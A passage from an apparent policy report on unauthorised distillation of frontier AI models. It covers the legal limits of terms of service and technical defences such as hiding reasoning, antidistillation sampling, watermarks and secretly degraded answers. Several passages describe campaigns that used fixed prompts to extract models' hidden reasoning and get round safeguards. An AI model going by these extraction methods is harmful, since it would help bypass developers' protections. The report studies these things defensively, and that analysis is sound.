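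Charging for distillation would not change this by itself. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* proposes a legal, paid way to transfer capability that excludes the newest frontier models, while American companies continue to make unauthorised foreign distillation more expensive. In the first example, a fee of 45 would leave the leader and the follower each with costs of 75, but the follower would still spend nothing on oversight unless the licence required it. The fee would repay the leader for its capability and could help it afford oversight, but it wouldn't make the follower's model safer.

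### The others who pay

Customers of the leading companies bear the burden of oversight through identity checks and refusals as well as prices. The strictest US models refused many safe requests in the cybersecurity test by Saebo and colleagues. A security engineer who gets a refusal has to do the work by hand, ask for special access or switch to an open-weight model. Defences against distillation can add to this burden. Customers of the cheaper models gain from distillation, at least at first, which is why Just Security describes it as a subsidy to the global AI market at American developers' expense.

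Outside researchers do some of the oversight that developers don't. They depend on access to models, including commercial ones, which Toner noted that academics often distil. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that developers publish a small open model alongside each frontier one, which would take one extra distillation run. Researchers could use the small model to develop safety methods that would also work on the larger one. The proposal draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that companies invest too little in ideas that others can copy. Safety methods are ideas of this kind, so a company that develops a better one pays for it while its competitors share the benefit.

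Companies that build products on an open-weight model take over the work that its developer skipped. If 50 of them each spend 2 on filters and tests, they spend 100 in total, five times what the leader in the example spent, and each protects only its own product. The developer could do some of this work once for all of them, such as testing for dangerous abilities, but every company would still need safeguards for its own users. A small company may lack the staff to do its share.

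Taxpayers pay for the government testing of these models by CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Where nobody pays for enough oversight, the people a model harms bear the losses. Suppose oversight costing 20 would prevent expected harm of 60, of which the developer would bear only 10 through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that counted only its own losses would not pay for that oversight, whether or not it had copied another developer's model, and the other 50 would fall on everyone else.

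## Can terms of service and existing law stop unauthorised distillation?

A leading developer that pays for oversight out of its profits has a reason to stop rivals from training on its answers. Its first legal defence is its terms of service, the contract customers accept when they sign up. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined the legal routes open to an American developer and found serious obstacles on all of them.

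### What the clauses forbid

*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) explains that AI companies care about such clauses because contracts decide who gets the value of the learning that builds up through training and feedback. A lasting advantage in AI comes more from that learning than from any single output. The table shows clauses that Henderson and Lemley collected. Companies often revise their terms, so later versions may differ.

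| Developer | Date of terms | Rule on using outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | No use of output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | No developing competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI models |
| Google (Gemini API) | February 2025 | No developing "models that compete with the Services" |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | July 2024 | No use to "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" |
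| Meta (Llama 2, open-weight) | July 2023 | No use of output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family |
| Meta (Llama 3.1, open-weight) | July 2024 | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |

OpenAI's and Google's clauses depend on whether the new model competes with theirs. A hospital that used ChatGPT's answers to train a small model for sorting its letters would probably comply with OpenAI's terms. Anthropic's clause is less clear, because its ban on training "any" model could apply to everything or only to competing products. Microsoft's clause is not limited to competing models.

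Open-weight licences are often looser. Meta banned using Llama 2 to train other models but had dropped the ban by Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's licence notice for R1 expressly allows distillation. An American company can therefore train on R1's answers without breaking a contract, while DeepSeek cannot do the same with GPT's answers.

The sellers also restrict who may buy. Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*. Breaches of this rule are easier to prove than breaches of the training clause, because Anthropic records where requests come from.

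### Who agreed to the terms

American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but do not enforce terms merely posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button falls between these two cases. Henderson and Lemley found that ChatGPT used such a notice and that Anthropic made new users accept its terms, so anyone who opens an account with either company has probably made a contract.

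But the account holder may not be the company that trains the model. The laboratories Anthropic accused in February 2026 allegedly bought access from proxy services, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. OpenAI described similar "third-party routers" in its letter to a House committee that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The proxy accepted the American company's terms, but the laboratory may have accepted only the proxy's, and a contract binds only those who made it. To enforce its terms against the laboratory, the American company would have to show that the proxy acted on the laboratory's behalf or that the laboratory's own staff opened accounts.

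Terms of service are even harder to enforce against a laboratory that buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally let customers share their answers, so even the seller of the transcripts may not have broken the terms. Owners can enforce copyright and patents against anyone, but a contract does not bind each new holder of a text.

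A developer could instead sue the laboratory for inducing the proxy to break its contract, which lawyers call tortious interference. The social media company X made this claim against Bright Data, which collects and sells public data from websites. X lost in 2024 because the judge held that federal copyright law overrode the claim. AI companies could lose for the same reason.

### Why copyright offers little help

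Copyright would solve the problem of resellers, because the owner could sue anyone who copied the text. But Henderson and Lemley think most model outputs have no copyright, since no human wrote them. Several AI companies also disclaim ownership of the answers or assign any rights to the customer, so any copyright in an answer would probably belong to the person who asked for it.

Copyright in the model's weights does not help either, because distillation does not copy them. A court also might not treat the weights as a human creation, since they are numbers that a training process produces automatically. A developer might claim copyright in its selection of training data, but American law protects a collection only if someone chose its contents with some creativity, and the model's answers rarely resemble any particular item in it.

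A company could also argue that its model stores text the company wrote, which would make each answer a partial copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to avoid this argument because authors suing them claim that models store copyrighted books.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act probably does not prohibit prompts that draw out a model's hidden reasoning. The Act bans bypassing technical locks only on copyrighted works, and the US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting round a model's guardrails does not count as bypassing a lock.

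### When copyright law overrides a contract

The lack of copyright in the answers can also undermine a contract that restricts their use. Section 301(a) of the US Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contracts are a matter of state law. Pre-emption can apply even to material that is too unoriginal for copyright protection. Otherwise a company could use its terms of service to control text that Congress left free for everyone.

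Most courts ask whether the state-law claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as that element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

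Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to a dispute over distillation. Like Genius, an AI company has no copyright in the text it provides and wants to use its terms to control what others make from it. The company would have a better chance of enforcing those terms in a court that follows *ProCD*.

Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, rejected X's claims against Bright Data under another form of pre-emption, which bars state-law claims that obstruct the purposes of federal law. He reasoned that X wanted to exclude others from posts that its users owned, and that its terms would have removed the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and taken material out of the public domain.

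Henderson and Lemley think all three reasons apply to AI companies. The companies do not own their models' answers, they have told customers that any rights in the answers belong to the customers, and they rely on fair use for their own training. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, but his court covers San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

Alsup set apart contracts negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so a signed agreement with a large customer might survive. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute closer to that situation. Fastcase, a legal research company, alleges that Alexi used its licensed database to train and run a competing AI product. Alexi denied any breach before the suit. The case concerns a database rather than a model's answers, but it could show how a court treats a negotiated ban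 on building a competing product.

Rules about who may open an account would probably hold up better in court than rules about training. A ban on false identities or on customers in China controls access to the service, which copyright law does not regulate. A company alleging distillation might therefore have a stronger case if it sued over fraudulent accounts instead, though it would probably recover less in damages.

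A ban on competing models also raises questions under competition law. A company is usually free to refuse to serve a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it serves a customer only on condition that the customer does not compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred the customer from making competing software for 99 years. AI companies' clauses are less extreme, but they too could prevent lawful competition.

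### Are the answers trade secrets?

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. A model's answer that a customer has bought and may publish does not fit this definition well. The Chinese commentary *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (Huxiu, 2026) says that model outputs usually don't qualify as trade secrets. US trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product functions.

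Hidden reasoning traces, such as those Alibaba allegedly got from Claude with a fixed instruction, may be a better basis for a claim because sellers deliberately withhold them. The federal trade secrets law lists misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening accounts under false names might count. The defendant could reply that a seller has not protected a secret well if customers can get it by typing an instruction. The seller would also have to show that the traces improved the rival's model, which Huxiu expects to be very hard.

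### Does distillation count as hacking?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who enter a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. Many courts used to apply it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched a database he was allowed to use, but for a forbidden purpose. The court held that he had not exceeded his access because he was entitled to see the information. By the same reasoning, a customer does not commit hacking by training a model on answers it was allowed to buy.

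How the customer gained access may matter more. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A laboratory that returns through new accounts after a ban is in a similar position, although the AI developer would have to prove that the same laboratory controlled them.

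Theft would make the case stronger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report by the security news site The Hacker News, says the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid service. A laboratory that knowingly used other customers' keys accessed the service without permission, whatever it did with the answers. But ClawBeat does not identify which company used them, and a proxy may have stolen the keys without the knowledge of the laboratories it served.

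An older legal claim, trespass to chattels, treats interference with someone's computers like damage to their property. California's highest court requires harm to the computers themselves, not just lost business. In late 2024 Judge Alsup let X proceed with a claim that Bright Data's data collection had caused server failures. A distiller that spreads paid requests over thousands of accounts is unlikely to do that much harm to a large AI provider's servers.

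### What a lawsuit could recover

Even if a court held the training clause enforceable, the developer would have to prove a breach and the resulting loss. The court could order the defendant to hand over its training records, which would supply the evidence that outsiders lack. A Chinese company could refuse and risk losing the case by default.

The loss is harder to measure. The answers that Anthropic counted in February 2026 would have cost little even at list prices, and Anthropic received some payment for them unless the buyers used stolen cards or keys. To claim more, Anthropic would have to show how many customers Claude lost to the copy, and how many of them chose the copy because of skills it learned from Claude. In the Bright Data case, the judge found that X had not shown any injury from the collection of posts that X did not own.

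The developer also has to collect the money. Huxiu points out that American authorities would struggle to prosecute people overseas or enforce judgments against them. Let $D$ be the damages a court would award, $p$ the chance of winning, $c$ the share of the award that the company could collect, and $L$ its legal costs. Considering only the money, a lawsuit is worthwhile if

$$p\,c\,D > L$$

Suppose a lawsuit costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of success. If the company could collect only a fifth of the award from a defendant in China, the damages would have to exceed $167 million for the suit to cover its costs on average. Against an American company that could pay in full, $33 million would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much a defendant's location matters. Alibaba would be easier to collect from than a laboratory with no assets outside China, because it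 does business in many countries.

A suit by OpenAI against xAI would avoid several of these difficulties, because xAI is in the United States and Elon Musk has admitted the training in court. OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that its clause was valid and that it had lost money.

### Has any developer sued?

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no model developer had tried to enforce its terms in court, although some had suspended accounts. Meta had sent copyright notices to people sharing its first Llama model, but gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax when it accused them in February 2026, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It made its later accusations against Alibaba in a letter to officials and a public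 report. That June, a Chinese expert said Anthropic was using "litigation" to build barriers, but the article that quoted him mentioned no case.

The companies may have reasons to avoid court even where they could win. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer that sued over its terms might lose and strengthen the pre-emption rule. That would not necessarily hurt companies that collect web pages for training, because the same rule would protect them from the pages' owners. They would therefore gain little from persuading a court that terms of service are binding. As an example, Henderson and Lemley note that Google, which owns YouTube, had not sued AI companies that reportedly collected videos from the site against its terms.

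Government enforcement would spare the company the cost of suing. In February 2025 Melissa Holyoak, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. Such a case would not depend on DeepSeek having a contract with OpenAI, but the commission would still need evidence of the training.

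### The accusers' own training data

American developers trained their models on other people's work, often without permission, and critics see a double standard when these developers object to rivals training on their models' outputs. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. That December, writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two other companies over pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). YouTube creators have accused OpenAI, Amazon and Apple of collecting videos in breach of the site's terms, according to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*.

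Chinese critics add that the accusers want to stop others from catching up as they did. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-owned Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months after the article.

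Anthropic has a partial legal defence, because a US judge ruled that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use, and the settlement concerned the claim that Anthropic had pirated copies, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude*. But if a company may train on a book without its author's permission, a rival can make a similar argument for training on Claude's answers. Henderson and Lemley call it an "uncomfortable asymmetry" for the law to allow the first and prevent the second.

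The defenders can point instead to how the distillers got the text, since using false names to get past a ban differs from reading a public web page. The difference is smaller for the companies accused of downloading pirated books, and for those that the YouTube creators allege got round technical protections to collect videos.

Another difference is that a model trained on Claude's answers can compete with Claude for customers, while a model trained on a novel seldom replaces the novel. The difference is smaller for journalists and reference publishers, since people may read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting their sites.

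An unsafe copy may also be dangerous whether or not the original developer behaved fairly. That is a good reason for safety rules that apply to every developer, including those that accuse others of distillation, but not for a clause that protects one company's sales.

### What the clauses do for oversight

Even if a court fully enforced the training clauses, they would not require anyone to make a model safe. A rival that trained on Claude's answers would break Anthropic's terms no matter how thoroughly it tested its model. If Anthropic sued a rival that had done no testing and settled for money, the rival could go on selling an unsafe model.

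Developers have separate rules against harmful uses, such as impersonation or disinformation. Henderson and Lemley think these rules are more likely to survive pre-emption than bans on competition, because they aim to prevent harm rather than control copying. But they bind only the developer's own customers, and someone who uses a distilled model has agreed to that model's terms, if it has any, rather than the original developer's.

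California's AI Transparency Act shows the limits of using contracts for public oversight. It requires large AI providers to mark the content their systems generate, and to require by contract that licensees keep the marking function. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the function must cancel the licence within 96 hours. This rule would do nothing about a distilled model, because its developer never held a licence.

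The terms still restrict the companies and researchers that obey them. A university group that wanted to study how refusals pass from Claude to a smaller model would have to get permission, risk a ban or use an open-weight teacher. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research. In one case they describe, the image-generator company Midjourney threatened to "come find" users whose infringement cost it money, at a time when researchers were testing whether models could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney removed the threat after the researchers objected. Such research is a form of oversight, and the people who do it have more to fear from the terms than distillers who use false accounts.

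A company deciding whether to sue also has little reason to consider the harm an unsafe copy could do to other people. It would pay the legal costs, while other developers and the public would share much of the benefit of a win. Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those directly. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. If legislators treated bans on training as such terms, researchers could distil commercial models with less risk, but developers would lose one of their few legal arguments against large-scale copying.

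## What can developers do technically, and what do the defences cost?

Contracts do little to stop a foreign rival that buys access through resellers, so developers also try to make copying harder. They check who their customers are, hide their models' reasoning, alter answers and look for traces of their own models' text in other companies' models. All of these measures burden honest customers to some degree, and some make the original model harder for outsiders to check.

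### Identity checks and usage monitoring

A single request from someone copying a model usually looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The company becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It has built classifiers to find such patterns and separate tools to detect coordination between accounts.

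The US agencies' September advisory lists more warning signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These include accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large company. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most.

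Monitoring accounts one at a time can miss a distillation campaign. In July 2026 OpenAI detected a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and said people associated with Moonshot were at its core. Over 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That is about four each, too few to stand out in a per-account count. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and the pace rose sharply over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

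At that scale, even a small error rate affects many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and copiers control 20,000 of them, or one in 500. A detector catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 18,000 copiers and 99,800 honest customers, so about 85% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that copiers control, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest accounts that it flags, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to copiers is

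$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Copiers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18,000 | 99,800 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,000 | 9,980 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18,000 | 998 | 95% |

The company could run a second test on the flagged accounts. If this test had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, 16,200 copiers and 998 honest customers would remain flagged. But the mistakes are likely to be related. For example, an honest company that processes documents overnight would trigger warnings about both constant use and heavy traffic.

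Resellers make this worse by mixing requests meant to copy a model with requests from other customers. Anthropic says one large network did so to avoid detection. Banning such an account also cuts off customers who have copied nothing, although they may have broken the rules on access.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the press accounts of OpenAI's enforcement include a false-positive rate. A user who claims to avoid resellers raised the problem in a post on OpenAI's forum, *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, but one unverified complaint can't show how common false positives are. A wrongly banned customer at least knows about the ban and can appeal.

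### Hiding the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning. Customers paid the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all return summaries (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

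A model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. To avoid storing that reasoning, OpenAI sends an encrypted copy to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The operators in the July campaign tried to get models to reveal what these copies contained. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break the encryption or reach stored conversations. OpenAI has not said how often the attempts succeeded. Independent researchers found and reported related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards.

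OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November. It trained them to refuse requests for their reasoning, and classifiers check requests and answers for attempts to extract that reasoning and for leaks of it. Its interface also ties the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese report. If someone edits an earlier message, the interface discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can't read the new models' reasoning.

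OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of these changes, in which automated attackers adapted to the model's responses. They recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed both the defence and the test, and real attackers may try methods its automated ones did not. The 54.0% figure also means that hiding the reasoning protected OpenAI's previous flagship much less than customers or competitors might have assumed.

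Tying reasoning to a conversation can inconvenience honest developers. Some software shortens long conversations by removing old messages, and under the new rule this would also remove the reasoning that came after them. The model might then have to repeat that reasoning at the customer's expense.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives less certain protection than OpenAI's test suggests, because a copier can still train on the summaries. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was given the exact reasoning and the other only what a customer sees, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After reinforcement learning, it did better only with the most computing power tested,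 and with less, the other student did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks.

Javaheri and colleagues found even less benefit in mathematics. They trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama student on material derived from a teacher's summaries and answers, and another on the teacher's full reasoning. The second did better at first, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

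Reinforcement learning closes the gap because it rewards correct attempts, so a student can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A student that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of producing a correct answer in 64 attempts. If rough training material raises its success rate per attempt, $p$, to 1%, that chance rises to 47%. The student's test score hardly changes, but reinforcement learning is much more likely to have a correct answer to reward. Javaheri and colleagues measured this pattern in their own students. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of problems a student could solve in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on a single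 attempt.

They therefore criticise earlier research, and Anthropic's evaluation, for testing defences immediately after distillation. A capable rival would normally continue with reinforcement learning, so a defence that looks good in such a test may achieve little. Their own experiments with reinforcement learning after distillation cover only mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's results suggest that exact reasoning may still be worth protecting for other skills, at least against a rival that can afford a lot of computing.

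Even if summaries don't stop copying, they can keep a model from revealing passwords and access keys it has seen, and they leave the copier with more work.

### Answers that make poor training data

A seller can also change its model's text so that a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this as the teacher model chooses each token. A language model normally picks its next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make a student trained on them perform worse.

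The seller doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. Write $\theta_P$ for the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\theta_P)$ for its loss on a skill that the seller wants to protect, such as mathematics. A higher loss means worse mathematics. Suppose a copier trained the proxy to write token $v$ after text $x$. One small training step of size $\eta$ would change the loss by approximately

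$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(v \mid x;\theta_P) \big\rangle$$

The seller wants tokens for which this number is large. Calculating it directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. But the same inner product also gives the rate at which $\log p(v \mid x)$ rises when the proxy's parameters move in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, which makes the proxy worse at mathematics. The seller can therefore make one slightly worsened copy of the proxy in advance and compare the two:

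$$\widehat{\Delta}(v \mid x) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number, $10^{-4}$ in the paper's experiments. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should make a student worse. The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$, then draws its next token from

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\Big)$$

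The temperature $\tau$ works as in ordinary sampling, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The seller chooses $\lambda$, the strength of the defence, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary sampling.

For example, suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, and $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the new probabilities are about 47.6%, 52.2% and 0.13%. The second token becomes the most likely, while the third remains very unlikely. The text stays readable because the defence mostly shifts probability among tokens that the teacher might have written anyway.

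Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The proxy and student came from different families, so the defence did not depend on guessing exactly which model the copier would use. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which also spoils the teacher's text as training data. To push the student's score below its score without distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher got only 20% of its answers right, whereas antidistillation sampling had the same effect with the teacher still getting 70% right.

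A teacher model that still gets 70% of answers right may have lost a good deal of accuracy to a defence. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) estimates that lowering the student's accuracy by about 40% lowers the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would pay for a model that much worse at mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative reduction in the teacher's accuracy would probably be too much for a company to accept.

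They also tested whether the defence has a lasting effect. They trained students of half a billion parameters on answers from a teacher whose accuracy the defence had cut by 10%, 30% or 86%. The defence clearly held the students back after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students trained at the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on normal answers, and better than one that had reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to teach much.

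The relative increase in computation depends on the teacher's size. Each token requires two extra passes through the proxy, so a 3-billion-parameter proxy nearly doubles the arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The same proxy would add relatively little to a frontier model's computation, though a small proxy might predict a large rival's student less well.

The US agencies suggest simpler changes to answers, such as reasoning in less depth, reaching a correct answer by varied routes or writing in an inconsistent style. They also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

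$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means nobody can tell much about one record from the result. Differential privacy hides single records but still lets people learn general patterns, which are what a distiller wants. Noise strong enough to hide those patterns would also spoil the answers for everyone else, and the agencies acknowledge that stronger protection can make a model less accurate. They recommend combining differential privacy with rate limits and monitoring.

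Changing answers only for accounts the seller suspects of distillation does much less harm to honest customers overall. But the defence then depends on how accurately the seller identifies those accounts, and the harm is concentrated on honest customers it wrongly suspects.

### Watermarks and planted answers

A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove afterwards that a rival trained on its model's answers. A watermark could help, because it puts a pattern in the text that may carry over into a model trained on that text. Traffic records can't show whether a rival used the answers for training.

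In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two parts at each position, according to the preceding words. The model slightly favours one part, which contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. A writer who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about $\gamma$ of the time. If a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ favoured ones, the evidence for a watermark is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

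The $z$-score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's count of favoured tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a text of 1,000 tokens that contains 560 favoured ones has a $z$ of 3.8. Chance would produce a score at least that high in about one of every 13,000 texts.

To test a suspected student, the seller has it write a lot of new text and looks for the same preference, which is detectable even if it is very weak. If 51% of 100,000 tokens were favoured, $z$ would be 6.3, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a billion. These figures assume that the tokens are independent, and repeated phrases would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

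A planted answer is a fingerprint that works like the invented streets mapmakers used to catch copyists. The seller trains its model to give odd answers to odd questions, then later puts those questions to the rival's model. If the seller plants 20 answers, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each one, the chance that the unrelated model gives three or more is about one in a million.

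Either test needs a strict threshold because a seller would check many models. A test that wrongly flagged one innocent model in 100 would flag about nine of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted, even if all were innocent.

Programming and mathematics, the main targets of the alleged campaigns, are hard to watermark. A line of code often has only one sensible next token, so the model can't choose another without making a mistake. Watermarks also tend to fail when someone rephrases the text, as Javaheri and colleagues point out. Planted answers aren't vulnerable to rephrasing in the same way, but they may never reach the student model if the copier sends only its own questions.

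A positive watermark test would show that the seller's text had reached the student model, but not how. Watermarked text would spread across the web, and a student could learn the pattern there, as DeepSeek's V3 may have learned from web text to call itself ChatGPT. The published accusations rest on evidence from accounts, traffic and prompts, not watermarks, and the defences Anthropic announced in February do not include watermarking.

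Watermarks and planted answers affect customers less than the other defences do. A weak watermark barely changes the text, and a planted answer affects only customers who ask the unusual question that triggers it. Some customers might object to hidden marks that show where their text came from, since many have the right to publish it as their own.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

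The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. Help Net Security adds that companies could move suspected operators to weaker models without notice. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice more narrowly, as applying to requests that a company is highly confident are malicious.

A company that gives worse answers to accounts it merely suspects, rather than only to those it has flagged with high confidence, could harm many honest customers. In the base-rate example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would lead the company to give worse answers to nearly 100,000 honest customers. A detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would still affect almost 10,000.

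Secrecy appeals to the seller because a banned copier opens another account, while one that doesn't know about the change may train on bad data for months. But the agencies themselves say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If a seller cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, a copier with about 100 questions whose answers it knew would have a good chance of noticing. An accountant who asked a few questions a day and couldn't check the answers probably wouldn't. Secret changes are therefore most likely to deceive honest customers whom the detector has flagged by mistake.

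A company learns that it has wrongly banned a customer when the customer complains, but a customer who quietly gets worse answers has nothing to appeal, so the company never learns its error rate. That customer is also paying for a model they aren't getting, which might count as deceptive under consumer protection law. Bad answers can hurt third parties too, if they end up in a business's software or a letter to a patient.

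Secretly degrading answers could also damage trust among customers whose answers have not been altered. Once customers know that a company does this, anyone who gets a poor answer may wonder whether the model made a mistake or the company degraded the answer on purpose. The company could promise never to degrade answers in secret, but it would then give up the defence.

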